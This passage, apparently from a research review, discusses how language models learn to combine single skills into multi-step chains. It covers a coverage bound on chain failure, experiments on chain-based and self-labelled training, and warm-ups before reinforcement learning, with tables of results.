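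| Random mixture of one to five | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| One problem, then two, and so on up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

If errors were independent, the untrained model would solve about 69 percent of two-problem chains, twice the share it actually solved. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough chance of solving the second problem after solving the first. That chance was 42 percent before training and 43 percent after RL on single problems, although the model solved 83 to 87 percent of such problems on their own. Training on gradually longer chains raised the chance to 68 percent.

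The order of training mattered as much as whether it included chains. A model that starts with chains of five solves about 4 percent of them, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. The model trained on a random mixture of chain lengths did worse than the untrained model. Poor coverage cannot explain this, because the mixture included every length in the table.

### The coverage bound

He and colleagues explain the gap with a limit on how often a model can fail at chains after learning single steps:

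P(chain fails) ≤ *C* × ε

Here ε is the *single-step error*, the share of single-step problems the model gets wrong when they come from the same mixture as its training. A *situation* is an operation together with the data it applies to. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a chain that has gone right so far, divided by its share of the single-step training. The *coverage factor* *C* is the largest of these ratios.

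Suppose a model learns single operations on lists, and one training problem in 1,000 is an insertion into an empty list. The model always gets this wrong and gets everything else right, so its single-step accuracy is 99.9 percent and ε is 0.001. In the test, every chain starts with an insertion into an empty list. That situation comes up once per chain and makes up 0.001 of the training problems, so its ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000. If no other situation has a higher ratio, the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which allows the model to fail on every chain. Its accuracy on chains is in fact 0 percent, because it gets the first step of each one wrong.

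The robot that could not get a key out of a half-open drawer had the same problem, because its training with the key had not included narrow gaps.

Coverage is best when each situation is as common in training as it is in the chains. *C* then equals the number of steps, so a single-step error of 0.1 percent allows at most 1 percent of ten-step chains to fail. Even with such coverage, the errors can all fall on a step that every chain needs. He and colleagues describe a model that inserts the numbers 1 to *T* into a list in order and gets only the last insertion wrong. With ten numbers, it is right on 90 percent of single steps but never completes a chain. If its errors were independent and equally frequent, it would complete 35 percent of chains.

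In branching problems, two steps can be ready at once, and the model has to choose between them. No single-step problem contains this choice, so the bound gives no guarantee for branching problems, even if the model is perfect at single steps.

The bound gives only a maximum failure rate for chains, and He and colleagues did not measure the coverage factor in their experiments. Their proof also assumes that a model performs a step equally well alone and inside a longer problem. This was not true of the string-function model, which often answered a nested problem as if it contained only one function.

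### Why chain training carries back to single steps

The first step of a chain is itself a single-step problem. If a mistake on that step always makes the chain fail, a model that completes 90 percent of its chains must get the first step right at least 90 percent of the time, however long the chains are.

If a separate single-step test contains a different mixture of problems, a second coverage factor applies. Suppose deletions make up half the problems in the single-step test but only 30 percent of the first steps in chains, and the lists are otherwise alike. The factor is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, so a model that fails 10 percent of chains fails at most about 17 percent of single steps. This bound is weak for a model that fails most of its chains, and it holds only if the single-step situations also occur at the start of chains.

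Chains may also help because they stay difficult for longer. Under GRPO, the form of RL used in most of these studies, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems. After 50 training steps, the model's attempts all succeeded for more than half of the problems, and that share later levelled off at around 75 percent.

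The researchers made the problems harder by linking them in pairs. For example, the first problem might ask for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3. The answer is 7, and the second problem contains an unknown number that is 6 less than that answer. The researchers tested the trained models on six benchmarks of ordinary problems, four in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

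| Problems used for RL | Average on ordinary problems |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Pairs placed side by side without a link | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked pairs | 30.3% |
| Linked sets of three | 29.8% |

Linked pairs helped only when the model had to work out the first answer and use it, so the benefit did not come just from longer prompts or altered numbers. The gain on this model was small, but the same method raised the average on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base from 29.2 to 40.7 percent.

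### What single-skill training contributes

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue for teaching the separate skills first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies. Some questions required memorised facts, others required facts from the prompt, and combined questions required both. For instance, a prompt might name a newspaper's chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, whom the model had learned about in training.

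After SFT, the researchers tested the models on combined questions. The links in these questions, such as "spouse" or "business partner", were more familiar in some columns of the table than in others.

| SFT on | Familiar sequences of links | New sequences of familiar links | Links absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

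The separately trained skills did not combine well without further training. After RL on 12,800 combined questions, the model that had learned both skills nearly doubled its accuracy. Other models, chosen to start at a similar accuracy, had been taught a small number of combined questions by SFT, and they gained almost nothing from the same RL. Removing either skill from the first stage also prevented most of the improvement. For the model with both skills, as few as 50 combined examples made a significant difference.

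These "single" skills were more complex than inserting a number into a list. Questions of every kind involved two to five links, so the model had already learned to follow a chain within its memory and within a prompt, and then had to learn to switch between the two. That may be why so few combined examples were enough, and it makes the result compatible with the failures of models that had practised only one step at a time.

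In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on worked solutions for single skills, adding prefixes to encourage the models to write one solution after another when a problem needed several. Without seeing worked solutions to any combined task, these models did better on combined tasks than models trained on the same skills in the usual format. Part of the gap between training on single steps and training on whole chains may therefore arise because models trained on single steps learn to stop after one.

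### A model that joins its own answers

Training on chains requires correct answers, which may be hard to get for difficult problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had models produce the answers themselves. A model solves several small problems, and a fixed rule joins its answers into an answer for a larger problem. The model then trains on the larger problem with that answer as the label. The process repeats with even larger problems.

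One of their tasks was finding a route through a row of rooms connected by corridors. The rule joins the model's route through one room, the moves along the corridor, and the model's route through the next room. A small network, with about 14 million parameters, started with single rooms, and each of 12 rounds added one room, up to 13.

A network that started with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9 percent on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9 percent ended at 19.4 percent. A network that labelled the larger grids with its own direct attempts scored 0 percent on every grid with more than one room.

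The difference in starting accuracy grew because errors on individual rooms became errors in the labels for larger grids. In the first round, the weaker network got 21.4 percent of individual rooms wrong, and 38 percent of its labels for two-room grids were wrong, as expected if the errors were independent. By the last round, 77 percent of its labels for 13-room grids were wrong, compared with 4.7 percent for the stronger network.

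The method can also fail when the pieces are right but the joining rule is wrong. To label 1160 + 2245, the rule splits the numbers into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins the results as 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 has to carry into the 33. A network trained on these labels got 33.5 percent of sums with 8 to 23 digits right. When Shin and colleagues discarded every training problem with a carry across the split, it got 93.7 percent right. It could also solve many sums with such carries, probably because it had learned carrying inside the smaller blocks.

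In other cases, the labels are right but leave out answers that the model needs to learn. In a third task, the network had to find the length of the longest run of a repeated digit. The strings 01111 and 11200 have longest runs of four and two, but joining them makes a run of six. The rule would give four, so a filter discards the example. The network then never trains on a run longer than those in its original short strings. Long runs are rare, so it still scored 97.6 percent on strings of 11 to 83 digits. But its accuracy was close to zero on strings where the run across the join was three digits longer than any run in either half.

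### Commands learned one at a time

Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B on computer commands for processing text, which comes closer to testing separately trained skills. They taught the model 119 commands one at a time, and it got 118 right. They then asked it to connect two to six commands in a pipeline, where each command's output becomes the next one's input. It succeeded 5.2 percent of the time, and in about 70 percent of its answers it wrote only one command.

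The model seems to have learned to answer every request with one command. The coverage bound doesn't explain this failure, because the model has to write the commands without running them. The right second command therefore doesn't depend on the first one's output, and the model meets no unfamiliar situation partway through. At its single-command accuracy, it should have completed about 95 percent of six-command pipelines.

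After the model had three rounds of training on pipelines built from its own commands, its accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands rose to 88.1 percent. Accuracy also rose on pipelines of five and six commands, although the training pipelines had at most four.

The researchers kept 30 of the commands out of all training pipelines but continued training the model on them individually. Average accuracy was 73 percent on pipelines that contained one of these commands and 46 percent on pipelines made entirely of them. Learning to combine some commands therefore helped the model combine others, but only partly. The held-out commands were also only moderately new, because for each one the training pipelines included a command that used the same program with different settings.

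A model can also be made to use its single steps in sequence without further training. When the researchers split each pipeline into separate requests and joined the answers with their rule, the original model scored 94.9 percent, more than the trained one. This approach also did better than the trained model on the grids, but it did far worse on addition, scoring 23.2 percent against 93.7, because splitting the problem at test time reproduces the mistakes about carrying. Someone must also supply the split for every problem.

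### A short warm-up before RL

Training a model on chains it has labeled itself can also help it get started with RL, even when some of the labels are wrong. Shin and colleagues tested this with string functions similar to those of Yuan and colleagues, and with short Python programs that apply several functions in order. In a warm-up of only 24 rounds of updates, they trained the model to copy labels it had made for 512 problems. They then trained it by RL and compared it with a model that went straight to RL and generated twice as much text in training.

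| Task | RL alone | After the warm-up | After the warm-up and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four string functions | below 3% | 38.7% | 50.1% |
| Five string functions | 0% | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| Three Python functions | 54.3% | 22.1% | 55.6% |

On five string functions, the model without a warm-up never produced a correct answer, so it had no reward to learn from. The warm-up labels were only 77 percent correct, but they made correct attempts common enough for RL to reinforce, which meets the condition Kong and colleagues set out. On the Python programs, the starting model succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, so RL worked without the warm-up, which mainly saved computation.

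The string-function network's initial training covered single functions and every ordered pair of them, so it already had practice combining skills and had to extend short chains into longer ones. Its final score on five functions, 19.2 percent, was well below the 77.3 percent that the starting network scored when a program gave it the functions one at a time.

Warm-ups do not always help. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model trained with SFT on solutions to hard problems, then with RL, solved fewer of those problems than one trained with the paper's own method, which guides it with the opening of a correct solution. After SFT, the model's answers became much less varied and stayed that way, so it explored too little to find new solutions. The warm-up on string functions may have avoided this because it was short.

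### Single steps taken from the middle of a chain

He and colleagues could test their explanation more directly using their existing problems. A program generates all their chains, so it could save the list before each operation and turn each saved list into a single-step problem. A model trained on these problems would see each situation as often as a chain-trained model does, but would never have to carry a result forward during training. If it then handled chains well, poor coverage would be the cause of the gap. If it still failed, the missing ability would probably be carrying results forward or continuing after the first step. Qwen3.5-2B's single-command answers suggest that better coverage alone would not be enough.

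Neither He and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues asked a model to find the steps itself. The data-structure problems list the operations in order, the pipeline requests number them, and the longer problems that supply training labels are already split into steps. In the tests on mixed insertions and deletions, the model had also practised switching between the two in training, and only the length of the chain was new. A stricter test would train the model on chains for some pairs of operations, teach it other operations only singly, and then give it a starting list and a target list without naming the operations that connect them.
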